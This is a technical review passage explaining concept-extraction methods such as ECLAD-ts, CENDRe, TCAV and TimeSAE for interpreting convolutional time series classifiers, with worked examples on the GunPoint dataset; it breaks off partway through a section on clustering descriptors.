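# Concept extraction for explaining convolutional time series classifiers

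## Convolutional time series classifiers and what a concept is

Time series classification assigns a class to a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as an electrocardiogram, the vibration of a bearing or the path of a moving hand. GunPoint, a small dataset that appears in many papers in the field, contains recordings of hand movements. A man and a woman each performed two actions. In one, they drew a replica gun from a hip holster, pointed it at a target for a second and put it back. In the other, they made the same movement with an empty hand and pointed a finger. Each recording tracks the position of the right hand along one axis over 150 timesteps, and its label is the action performed.

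Both curves rise, stay flat while the actor points, and fall again. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, identify two differences: an extra lifting movement before the plateau when there is a gun, and an overshoot as the arm comes down when there is none. Convolutional neural networks separate the two classes with almost 100% accuracy, according to the review *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), but that accuracy doesn't show whether they rely on the lift, the overshoot, or some accident of the recording. To find out, concept extraction methods search a trained network for patterns it encodes similarly across many recordings, mark those patterns in the signal, and score how strongly each one affects the output.

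### What the network computes

A one-dimensional convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along the series. At each timestep it multiplies the weights by the values under them, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, writes this as

$$C_t = f(\omega \cdot X_{t-l/2\,:\,t+l/2} + b)$$

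where $X$ is the series, $\omega$ a filter of length $l$, $b$ the bias, and $f$ often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. His simplest example is the filter [1/3, 1/3, 1/3], which yields a moving average. Other weights pick out shapes. The filter [−1, 2, −1] gives a high value where a point stands above both its neighbours. The table below applies it, with a bias of −1, to an invented signal with one bump, and then to the same signal three steps later. The two end positions have no complete window and stay empty.

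| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum plus bias | – | −2 | −3 | 5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | – |
| After ReLU | – | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Signal, three steps later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After ReLU | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

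At the top of the first bump the sum is −1 + 8 − 1 = 6, and the bias lowers it to 5. In a real network, training sets these weights. It starts from random values and changes them step by step in the direction that lowers the error on the labelled examples.

A layer has many filters, each of which produces its own output series. Together these series form the layer's activation map, which has one row per timestep and one column per filter, or unit. Each filter in the next layer runs over all the columns at once, so it responds to combinations of the earlier patterns. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) describes a widely used network with three such layers, which have 128, 256 and 128 filters of lengths 8, 5 and 3. The network doesn't skip timesteps or merge neighbouring ones, so a GunPoint recording of 150 values produces activation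 maps of size 150 × 128, 150 × 256 and 150 × 128.

In the table, a bump that comes three steps later gives an activation of the same height three steps later. This property, called translation equivariance, follows from using the same weights at every position. If $S_k$ is a delay of $k$ steps, then $C(S_k X) = S_k C(X)$, and stacking layers preserves the equality. In practice it holds only roughly, because the filter runs off the series near the ends, and a layer that keeps every second timestep responds a little differently to a delay of one. Still, an overshoot at timestep 110 in one recording and at timestep 125 in another should give nearly the same row of activations if the surrounding signal is also similar. A search for similar rows can then find both without aligning the recordings. In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) give this property as the reason their descriptions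 of timesteps hardly depend on position.

The receptive field is the stretch of input that can influence one activation. For a single filter of length 3, it is three timesteps. A second layer of such filters widens it to five, because each of its three inputs draws on three timesteps and these overlap. As long as no layer skips timesteps, each layer adds its filter length minus one, so the last layer of the network by Wang and colleagues has a receptive field of 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14 timesteps. In very deep networks, the receptive field can be longer than the series, and then an activation at timestep 110 is poor evidence about what happened at that timestep.

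After its last convolution, this network averages each unit's activations over time. Each class's raw score, or logit, is a weighted sum of these averages. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2 for "gun" and 0 for "no gun" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Explanation methods often use a class's logit because its probability also depends on the other classes' logits.

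Many of these methods also need the input gradient, which is the derivative of a logit with respect to each input value while the weights stay fixed. It measures how fast the logit would change if one measurement were slightly higher. Suppose the logit in the invented example is the sum of the activations after the ReLU, which is 5. The gradient is then −1 at position 3, 2 at position 4, −1 at position 5 and zero elsewhere. Raising the peak from 4 to 4.1 lifts the logit to 5.2. The two shoulders are part of the bump but have a negative gradient, because lower shoulders would make the peak stand out more. A timestep's gradient can therefore differ from how much that timestep contributed to the logit.

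### Explaining one prediction

Concept extraction is a post-hoc method, meaning that it analyses a trained model without changing its architecture or training. The alternative is to build a classifier that people can read directly. *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* (2020) describes such a classifier. It turns windows of the series into strings of letters and fits a linear model to pieces of those strings, so every piece has a visible coefficient. On GunPoint, the largest coefficient, 0.066, belongs to the piece "cbaab", which can be traced back to a stretch of the curve. Post-hoc methods are for people who have a convolutional network and want to keep it. Their explanations may misdescribe the network because they are calculated separately from it, a risk that a readable model avoids.

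Post-hoc explanations are either local, about one prediction, or global, about the behaviour of the model over a whole dataset. The class activation map is a local one. Researchers devised it for images, and Wang and colleagues carried it over to time series. Write $A_m(t)$ for the activation of unit $m$ in the last convolutional layer at timestep $t$, and $w_m^c$ for the weight between that unit and class $c$. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, the logit is

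$$z_c = \sum_m w_m^c \sum_t A_m(t) = \sum_t \sum_m w_m^c A_m(t).$$

The second form only changes the order of the sums, but it splits the logit into one term per timestep, and that term is the map:

$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(t) = \sum_m w_m^c A_m(t).$$

The method needs a network that averages over time just before its final layer. When the last activation map is shorter than the series, Wang and colleagues stretch the result to the length of the input. *Deep learning for time series classification* compares the maps of two networks on GunPoint and finds them very similar. The steep parts of the curve contribute most, including a small bump early in the gun-draw recordings, while the plateau contributes almost nothing. This result is plausible, and the dataset is simple enough for people to check it by eye.

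*Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) points out that the map's scores use the weights of the predicted class, whatever the true class is. On a misclassified recording, the bright regions therefore mark the evidence for the wrong class, which can mislead anyone studying the model's mistakes.

A larger limitation is that the map sums over units. If two units each have a weight of 1, their activations might be 4 and 0 at timestep 30, and 0 and 4 at timestep 120. The map shows a score of 4 at both timesteps, although the network encodes them in entirely different ways. Conversely, when the same pattern is highlighted in fifty recordings, nothing in the fifty maps connects the occurrences. The map can't show whether two highlighted regions contain the same kind of pattern, because the sum discards the individual activations needed to tell.

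### What a concept is

Concept extraction keeps those numbers. It compares whole rows of activations and groups the ones that resemble each other, over all recordings at once. Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, describe the result for networks that classify images, and their definition carries over to time series. A concept has three parts:

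- a representation inside the network, in the simplest case one vector of activations, which serves to decide whether the concept is present in an input and, in some methods, where;
- a set of examples with the relevant regions marked, from which a person can work out what the pattern is;
- an importance score, a number for how strongly the pattern affects the model's output.

The first part comes from the network alone, so a concept need not match anything that people have a word for. A cluster may mark stretches of signal in which nobody recognises anything, so although papers in the field tend to describe concepts as understandable to humans, this is only a hope about the second part. The third part is needed because a network can encode a pattern distinctly but hardly use it. The GunPoint plateau, for example, looks different from the slopes on either side, so it could well be a concept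 of its own with a score near zero.

A concept is a global explanation because its examples come from the whole dataset. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that a local map gives no direct insight into how the model will behave on other data. They also worry that, in applications that rely on local maps, people who judge the model from individual predictions are open to confirmation bias.

### Shortcuts

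Much of the demand for global explanations comes from models taking shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that isn't part of the intended way of solving the task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The correlation may exist in the world, as with water behind waterbirds, or data collection may introduce it. Training does little to prevent shortcuts because it supplies only inputs and labels, not how to get from one to the other. If the unintended cue is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended one, the model tends to rely on it.

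The survey mentions a case from sheet-metal production, where models that predicted product quality from sensor data relied on production speed and neglected the forces on the metal. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites an earlier finding that a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease in a standard corpus with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments alone. Differences in recording conditions between patients and the other speakers are a likely explanation.

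Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, deliberately created a shortcut in the GunPoint dataset. They added a small spike at a fixed position to every training recording of one class, left the test recordings unchanged, and retrained a convolutional network. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about chance level. They treated 40 two-class datasets this way, and 24 showed a clear effect.

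Their detector for such spikes uses the gradient of the training error, instead of a logit, with respect to the input. For each class, they average this gradient over all recordings at each timestep and compute the largest timestep's share of the total. In GunPoint, that share rose from 0.04 to 0.22 for the class with the spike. With an alarm threshold of 0.15, the detector caught 19 of the 24 altered classes and raised no alarm on the unaltered datasets. However, the highest share in any unaltered dataset was 0.146, just below the threshold, so the detector may raise false alarms on new data.

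This is also a global method, but averaging by timestep works only because the spike never moves. If a cue appears early in one recording and late in the next, its gradient spreads over many timesteps and none stands out. Grouping by activations doesn't need a fixed position, because of equivariance, and can in principle gather a moving cue into one concept. Someone who knows the task must still judge whether that concept is a shortcut. For example, a high score on production speed is a fault if the model should judge the forces on the metal, but not if it should estimate speed.

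ECLAD-ts and its successor CENDRe follow the same procedure. They describe each timestep of each recording by the network's activations, cluster these descriptions into concepts, locate every concept in the input signal, and score its effect on the prediction. Both papers test the method on synthetic data with patterns planted at known positions, then compare the marked examples and their scores with what people know about the task.

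## Choosing a concept method for a time series model

ECLAD-ts and CENDRe suit a user who has a trained convolutional network, can read its activations, and doesn't know which patterns to look for. Other users may already suspect a particular pattern, have a model that only returns predictions, or be able to train a different one. The methods differ mainly in what the user must supply, such as labelled examples or access to the network's internals, and in what they return.

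### Testing a suspected pattern

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, for image classifiers. The user defines a concept after training, by collecting examples of it. To test the overshoot in GunPoint, an engineer would gather recordings that contain one, plus a set of random recordings. Both sets go through the network up to a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface. The vector $v$ perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the overshoot examples, is the concept activation vector. If $a(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on recording $x$, the sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept is

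$$S_c(x) = \nabla_a z_c(a(x)) \cdot v,$$

which is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations move a little in the direction of the concept. In an invented layer with two units, a gradient of (2, −1) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "overshoot" raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of a class's recordings for which this number is positive. It counts signs only, so a score of 0.9 is compatible with a very weak effect in every recording.

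With this method, users can ask about a model in their own vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a user can ask whether the concept "woman" influenced the output of an image classifier that recognises doctors, even though no training label mentioned it.

However, a separator's accuracy on the examples used to fit it is weak evidence that it has captured the concept. For a GunPoint recording, the last activation map of the three-layer network by Wang and colleagues has 150 × 128 = 19,200 values. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of fifty recordings, even random ones. Users therefore need to check the separator on examples that weren't used to fit it. TCAV also repeats the fit with many random sets and rejects concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from those of random directions.

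Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, applied the method to BENDR, a large model of electrical brain activity. They formed concepts from EEG datasets that others had labelled and from anatomical definitions, and report that both gave useful insight into the model's representations. BENDR is a transformer, so the method can also be used on models that aren't convolutional. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, tested vibration concepts on networks that detect damaged bearings. They found the explanations intuitive, but warn that users must first validate the assumptions behind them. TCAV, for example, assumes that a single direction in the activations can represent the concept.

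Küsters and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to frequencies. They created the negative examples by applying handcrafted filters to the series, according to Holzapfel and colleagues' ECLAD-ts paper. This avoids labeling recordings one by one, but someone must still decide which frequencies to test.

The main weakness of concept testing is that someone must choose the concepts in advance. Preparing examples takes effort and expertise, and the test covers only the chosen concepts. A network could score well on both the lift and the overshoot and still rely on a recording artefact, which the test would miss if nobody had prepared examples of it.

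### Clustering the segments that activate a unit

Users who have no list can start from the network's units and look for the stretches of input that make each one respond strongly. Cho, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes*, developed such a method under the name CPHAP (Clustered Pattern of Highly Activated Period). It has four steps:

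1. For each unit, set a threshold that only 5% of its activations over the dataset exceed.
2. In each series, find the positions where the unit exceeds its threshold, and mark the union of their receptive fields in the input.
3. Cluster the marked segments of a layer with a self-organising map, here a grid of 8 × 8 typical curves that training arranges so that similar curves lie close together.
4. Average the segments in each of the 64 clusters and calculate their variance at each timestep.

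The user supplies a trained network and a set of series and gets back typical curves with a band of variation around them. Each layer needs its own clustering because segment lengths differ between layers, ranging from 15 to 91 timesteps in one residual network.

Cho and colleagues also linked units to classes by counting which patterns activate a unit and which patterns occur in a class. In UWave, a dataset of eight hand gestures recorded with accelerometers, they connected unit 10 with a W-shaped curve that is typical of class 6. The method is best used to show what one unit responds to. It can also flag a new segment that falls into a cluster with high variance, which suggests that the training data contained few segments like it.

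One test of CPHAP kept its segments intact, disturbed the rest of the input, and measured how much a unit's activations changed. For comparison, the test was repeated keeping an equal number of timesteps picked by layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes an output score backwards over the input. When the disturbance was Gaussian noise, activations changed about 5% less with the CPHAP segments. When points were replaced by zero, the advantage fell from about 6% to nothing as more of the series was disturbed. The test did not measure how a pattern affects the prediction.

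CPHAP handles one channel. MultiVISION (Younis, Zerr and Ahmadi, 2022) extends it to several channels and extracts patterns from every combination of them, so a pattern can involve more than one sensor. MultiVISION leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas *MTS2Graph* (Younis, Hakmeh and Ahmadi, 2023) uses the same kind of extraction as the first stage of a new classifier. *MTS2Graph* creates the combinations by setting the remaining channels to zero. This produces three versions of each series with two channels and 1,023 with ten, and a network may respond oddly to zeroed channels if its training data contained none.

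MTS2Graph then clusters the segments with K-shape, an algorithm that tolerates shifts in time, and turns the clusters into the nodes of a graph. Each arrow between nodes is weighted by how often the second pattern follows the first. The method links the graphs of the different layers, calculates a vector for every node, and adds up these vectors within short sections of each series. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, uses these sums to classify the series.

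MTS2Graph's graph records the order in which patterns occur, which the clusters alone don't. For example, in two UWave recordings from different classes, pattern 25 comes second in a sequence of three in one recording and last in the other. Over ten datasets, MTS2Graph had an average accuracy rank of 3.5, the best of the methods compared, although its differences from several other methods weren't statistically significant. But the trees make the prediction instead of the original network, so the graph is only indirect evidence of how that network classifies.

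All these methods need short receptive fields, because in a deep network a segment can grow to the length of the whole recording.

### Learning concept vectors that preserve the prediction

With the methods so far, the user cannot tell whether the concepts found are enough to account for the model's predictions. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced for images in 2020, addresses this by learning a set of concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$ in the activation space of one layer. At each position it multiplies the activations by each vector and sets products below a threshold to zero. A small additional network $g$ rebuilds the layer's activations from the remaining concept scores alone, and the later layers of the original model make a prediction from the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts the vectors and $g$ so that this prediction is correct. Two further loss terms keep each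 vector close to activations that really occur and push different vectors apart.

Completeness measures how much of the model's accuracy survives the bottleneck:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy through the concepts} - \text{chance accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of the original model} - \text{chance accuracy}}.$$

Suppose a two-class model reaches 97% accuracy and its bottlenecked version reaches 90%. With chance accuracy at 50%, completeness is (90 − 50)/(97 − 50) = 0.85. A score of 0.3 would mean that the concepts leave out important information. The method divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, which average how much each concept adds to different subsets of the others.

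A high value means that the concept scores contain enough information for the prediction, but $g$ is new and may use that information differently from the original layers. Redundant concepts are also a problem. Holzapfel and colleagues found that one good concept can be enough for simple time series tasks, so if several concepts carry the same information, leaving out any one of them does not reduce the retrained bottleneck's accuracy. In their experiments, the importance scores did not converge to coherent values for several random seeds and numbers of concepts.

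### Training a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input as a list of features and reconstructs the input from that list. In a sparse autoencoder the list is long, but training penalises active features, so each input activates only a few. Language model researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on a model's activations, but *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains one on the time series themselves, together with the outputs of the model to be explained.

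The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ produces the concept activations, and a feature counts as active only if it exceeds its own learned threshold. The decoder $g$ turns them back into a series. If $f$ is the model to be explained, the training loss is

$$\|x - g(\mathcal{E}(x))\|^2 + \eta\,\|\mathcal{E}(x)\|_0 + \|f(x) - f(g(\mathcal{E}(x)))\|^2 + \alpha L_{cc} + \lambda L_{cf}.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes the number of active features (with $\eta$ now a weight), and the third penalizes differences between the outputs of $f$ for the reconstruction and the original. The term $L_{cc}$ penalizes the encoder's errors in recovering new combinations of concepts after they are decoded. The last term, $L_{cf}$, encourages the same change to an individual concept to have a similar effect on the output of $f$ across different inputs.

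TimeSAE produces a dictionary of features that the user can switch off one at a time. Decoding the altered features gives a complete new series, so the user can see how the model responds without deleting parts of the signal. Oublal and colleagues used it to explain a transformer that classified electrocardiograms and physical activities, the forecasting models PatchTS and DLinear, and large pretrained models such as TimeGPT, which they accessed through an interface that returns only predictions. They switched off the relevant concepts and measured the squared change in output. TimeSAE had the best average rank among eleven methods over five datasets. On the activity data it scored 2.15, against 2.05 for the next best method, CounTS, but on electrocardiograms CounTS scored higher, at 1.86 to 1.78.

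In a test of which parts of the loss matter, removing the third term lowered agreement with the known relevant timesteps from 0.741 to 0.531, close to the 0.521 of a plain sparse autoencoder. The paper reports these figures for the synthetic dataset FreqShapes, but another of its tables lists the same two values for the full method, 0.741 and 2.12, under an energy dataset, so it's uncertain which data the comparison describes.

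This evidence is indirect for a convolutional classifier because the main comparison includes no convolutional model and no method that clusters activations. TimeSAE's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model's internals, but this also means that a feature may describe the data instead of the network. Holzapfel and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier autoencoder method, arguing that features taken from the data may not be the ones the model learned, especially when the model relies on a shortcut. TimeSAE's third loss term reduces the risk by tying the reconstruction to the model's output. However, ordinary gradient training of that term requires derivatives of $f$, so a user who can only request predictions would need to find out how to train it before choosing the method. Naming the features requires labelled examples, much as in TCAV, although TimeSAE allows a curved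 boundary between the groups.

### Building concepts into the classifier

Users who can still replace their model can choose one that calculates with readable concepts from the start. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, present STELLE, a classifier whose concepts are formulae in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. The formula

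$$F_{[30,40]}(x_1 \ge 2.156)$$

means that channel $x_1$ reaches at least 2.156 at some point between timesteps 30 and 40. Replacing $F$ ("eventually") by $G$ ("globally") would require it to stay there for the whole interval. Each formula also has a robustness, a number for how clearly a signal satisfies or violates it. If $x_1$ peaks at 2.5 in that interval, the robustness is 2.5 − 2.156 = 0.344.

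STELLE generates many short formulae at random and keeps those that behave differently from one another on a fixed set of signals. It then describes each series by how well the series matches the formulae and how unusual its robustness values would be in other classes. A small neural network predicts the class from these numbers. To explain a prediction, STELLE finds the formulae that most influenced the output, adjusts their thresholds and simplifies them. The formula above explains the prediction for one recording in ERing, a dataset of hand gestures.

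A statement like this is more precise than a highlighted curve, and an engineer can check it against new data. On the ERing dataset, explanations of correctly classified recordings contained fewer than four symbols on average. Explanations of whole classes were less successful. They averaged about 100 symbols on the Epilepsy dataset, and across three datasets the class formulae alone had a recall of only 50% to 75%. Even when the concepts are readable, the model as a whole is not, because a neural network still combines them.

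Using STELLE also lowers accuracy. It averaged 0.64 over ten datasets. It scored 0.88 on Cricket and 0.84 on ERing, where InceptionTime, a convolutional network, scored 0.99 and 0.92. STELLE was slightly ahead on EthanolConcentration, at 0.32 against 0.28.

### Clustering descriptors: from ACE to CENDRe

Descriptor clustering developed from concept extraction for images. ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), by Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), replaced TCAV's hand-collected examples with image patches. It cuts each image into patches of several sizes, enlarges them to the size the network expects, clusters the resulting activations, and scores each cluster with TCAV. Users don't have to name concepts in advance, but the patch borders come from a separate segmentation algorithm and may not match what the network distinguishes. Enlargement would be a particular problem for time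 series. Stretching a 30-timestep overshoot to 150 timesteps makes it five times slower, and filters that respond to the original may not respond to the stretched version.

ECLAD, which Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe published in 2023, runs the whole image through the network once instead of using patches. It describes each pixel by the activations of several layers at that position, which together form a local aggregated descriptor. Clustering these descriptors yields the concepts. The pixels assigned to a cluster show where its concept lies, so the network's activations determine the concept's borders.

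Holzapfel, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe (2024) first applied ECLAD to time series in an extended abstract, *Concept extraction for time series with ECLAD*. They replaced the pixel descriptors with timestep descriptors and kept an importance score from earlier work on images. They extracted ten concepts from a network that classified GunPoint with 97.5% accuracy. The most important was the smooth curve directly after the main peak, which the method found wherever it occurred. One recording that the network wrongly classified as positive contained this concept but lacked the second and third most important ones, which they suggest explains the error. Because they judged the concepts by eye, the trial showed that the method can produce recognisable patterns, but not how often it does.

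ECLAD-ts (2025) keeps the clustering but changes the scoring. It scores each concept separately for each channel, because the channels of a time series may come from different sensors, whereas the colour channels of an image usually belong together. It also keeps the sign of the effect, which the 2024 version discarded, so a concept that makes the network less certain gets a negative score.

CENDRe (2026) chooses the number of concepts from the data, uses gradients to locate them, and can show them as frequencies as well as stretches of time. It also calculates a score for each class. The user still chooses the probe layers and the number of small clusters the search starts with.

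This family of methods needs neither labelled examples nor a replacement classifier, and it groups timesteps by what the network itself encodes. Unlike TCAV, it locates each concept in every series, and it can combine units that CPHAP would examine separately. However, users have to interpret unnamed clusters and have no completeness measure for checking whether something is missing. Both methods also depend on translation equivariance, so Holzapfel and colleagues limit CENDRe to one-dimensional convolutional networks and leave transformers to future work.

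Posada-Moreno and Trimpe co-authored every version from ECLAD to CENDRe, and the results in these papers come from the methods' developers. The code for CENDRe is public, so other groups can repeat its experiments.

Users can also combine methods. For instance, someone who finds an unexpected cluster with CENDRe can collect clear examples of the pattern and test it with TCAV.

| Situation | Method | What the user supplies | What comes back |
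|---|---|---|---|
| A specific pattern is under suspicion | TCAV | Examples of the pattern, random examples, access to activations and gradients | The share of a class's inputs for which the pattern raises the logit |
| A specific frequency is under suspicion | Filter variant by Küsters and colleagues | Series and suitable filters | A test of whether the network responds to that frequency |
| The question is what single units respond to, and receptive fields are short | CPHAP for one channel, MultiVISION for several | A trained network and series | Typical curves that activate the units |
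| The order of patterns matters, and a new classifier is acceptable | MTS2Graph | A trained network and labelled series | A graph of patterns and a classifier built on it |
| The concepts must account for the model's accuracy | ConceptSHAP | A trained network, labelled series, a number of concepts | Concept vectors and a completeness value |
| The model's internals are hidden, or it isn't convolutional | TimeSAE | Series and the model's outputs | Features that the user can switch off |
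| The model is still open to change, and readable rules justify some loss of accuracy | STELLE | Labelled series | A new classifier with logical formulae as explanations |
| The convolutional network is fixed, and the relevant patterns are unknown | ECLAD-ts | Series, probe layers, a number of concepts, access to activations and gradients | Concepts located in time, with a score for each channel |
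| The same, but the patterns may be frequencies or their number is unclear | CENDRe | Series, probe layers, a number of small clusters, access to activations and gradients | Concepts located in time or frequency, with scores for each class and channel |

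## Describing each timestep by the network's activations

ECLAD-ts and CENDRe both begin by turning each recording into a list of local aggregated descriptors (LADs), one per timestep, as Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe did in *ECLAD* (2022) for the pixels of an image. A LAD records how the network encodes a position and its surroundings. Clustering uses only these descriptors, so it can't separate two patterns whose descriptors are nearly identical.

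TCAV and ACE flatten a whole activation map into a single vector. If the overshoot comes 15 timesteps later in one GunPoint recording than in another, its activations fall in different entries of that vector, so the two recordings look different even though the movement is the same. With one descriptor per timestep, nearly the same values appear 15 rows further down.

### Building the descriptor

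The construction has four steps:

1. Run the series through the trained network and save the activation maps of a few chosen layers, the probe layers.
2. Stretch each map along the time axis to a common length $T^*$ by linear interpolation.
3. Place the stretched maps side by side, so that the units of all probe layers form the columns of one wide table.
4. Read off each row of the table as the descriptor of one timestep.

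If the map $a_\ell(x)$ of probe layer $\ell$ has $T_\ell$ timesteps and $D_\ell$ units, the descriptor of timestep $t$ is

$$z_t(x) = \big[\,U(a_1(x))[t],\; \dots,\; U(a_L(x))[t]\,\big] \in \mathbb{R}^{D^*}, \qquad D^* = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_\ell,$$

where $U$ does the stretching and $[t]$ picks out row $t$. One series therefore gives a table of size $T^* \times D^*$.

The stretching is necessary because many networks shorten the series between layers, for instance by keeping every second timestep. Holzapfel and colleagues stretch every map to the length of the input in ECLAD-ts, but only to the length of the longest probe layer in CENDRe. If that layer has a quarter as many timesteps as the input, CENDRe has a quarter as many descriptors to cluster. CENDRe can work on the shorter grid because it later uses gradients to map back to the input.

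The first convolution combines the input channels, so a descriptor has no separate entries for them. A unit may respond to one sensor or several, and its activation alone doesn't show which.

### A small example

Suppose a hypothetical network with two layers of one unit each receives a series of eight timesteps with one bump, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Layer A applies the filter [0.2, 0.8, 0.2] without a bias and keeps the length of the series. At timestep 3, only the right-hand end of the filter overlaps the bump, so the output is 0.2. At timestep 4, the output is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Layer B doubles the larger value in each non-overlapping pair of neighbours in layer A, which gives the four values (0, 2, 2, 0).

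We stretch layer B to eight timesteps by placing each of its values at the middle of the pair of timesteps it came from and interpolating linearly between them. Timestep 2 is a quarter of the way from the first value to the second, so it gets 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Timestep 3 is three quarters of the way, so it gets 1.5. The first and last timesteps are outside the outermost midpoints, so they copy the nearest value.

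| Timestep | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer B, stretched | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Descriptor | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.2, 1.5) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0.2, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

Both papers specify linear interpolation but not how to align the two grids. If the first and last values of layer B were placed at timesteps 1 and 8, timesteps 2 and 3 would get 0.86 and 1.71 instead of 0.5 and 1.5. The choice matters little here, but anyone who reimplements the method should use the same alignment throughout.

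The eight descriptors contain four different vectors, each occurring twice, because the bump and both layers are symmetric. In a real network, the descriptors of the flanks before and after a bump would usually differ. The clustering step determines how the eight descriptors group into concepts.

### Choosing the probe layers

In the CENDRe paper, Holzapfel and colleagues call the choice of probe layers "the most critical hyperparameter" (a setting the user picks before running the method). They report how sensitive their results are to the number of small clusters but not to the choice of layers, so this is a judgement from experience. CENDRe uses the same probe layers as ECLAD-ts in three convolutional networks. The papers don't list how many units each layer has, so the numbers below come from the settings in CENDRe's appendix and the networks' standard designs. The one-dimensional versions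 may differ from those designs.

| Network | Probe layers | Units in each | Descriptor length |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime with 10 modules | Bottlenecks of modules 6 to 9, counting from 0 | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 128 |
| ResNet18 | Last activation of each of the four stages | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 960 |
| DenseNet121 | Convolutions between the dense blocks, plus the last convolution of the fourth block | 128, 256, 512, 32 | 928 |

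An InceptionTime module first reduces the number of units with a small convolution, called the bottleneck, and then applies filters of several lengths in parallel. For DenseNet121, the table in Holzapfel and colleagues' ECLAD-ts paper numbers the layers between the blocks from 0 to 3, but the standard network has only three such layers, so anyone reproducing the setup needs to check the layer names.

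Both papers describe the layers as evenly spaced through the network. That fits ResNet18 and DenseNet121, but the descriptor for InceptionTime uses only modules 6 to 9, the last four of ten.

Early layers cover a short stretch of signal and respond to simple shapes, such as a steep rise. Later layers combine these over a longer stretch. An early layer might encode the rise at the start of a GunPoint recording the same way whether or not the recording has the extra lift, while a later layer could distinguish the two cases by what comes next. Posada-Moreno and colleagues therefore combine low, middle and high layers, expecting finer concepts than the top layers alone would give.

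How much each depth contributes is untested for time series, but there is some evidence from images. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, developed NAVE, which clusters descriptors very similar to these. They trace the idea to hypercolumns, which are per-pixel vectors taken from several layers. Earlier work used hypercolumns to train segmentation models on labelled images. NAVE's maps follow the edges in the image more closely when shallow layers are included, while maps from the last block alone are coarse.

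They also trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict an image's class from the share of the image that each cluster covers. On CUB200, a dataset of bird species, it reached 61.6% with the last block of a ResNet50, 66.0% with the last two and 54.6% with the last three. They recommend using the last two blocks for large ResNets. This experiment measures how well the clusters predict the class, not how well they describe the network, but it suggests that adding probe layers doesn't always improve the descriptor.

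Residual connections further complicate the choice of layers. Many deep networks use them to add the input of a group of layers to its output, which lets information bypass the group. A layer inside the group may therefore encode a pattern that the rest of the network hardly uses. When Holzapfel and colleagues ran ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION for comparison, they chose a single layer that nothing can bypass, which in InceptionTime was bottleneck 9. The descriptors in ECLAD-ts and CENDRe also include bottlenecks 7 and 8, which lie inside a bypassed group if the network follows the usual design. These two methods then rely on the importance score to determine whether a concept affects the output.

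### When one layer outweighs the others

K-means, the clustering algorithm that both methods apply to the descriptors, compares them by Euclidean distance. The squared distance between timesteps $t$ and $s$ is a sum over all units of all probe layers:

$$\|z_t - z_s\|^2 = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{m=1}^{D_\ell} \big(a_{\ell,m}(t) - a_{\ell,m}(s)\big)^2,$$

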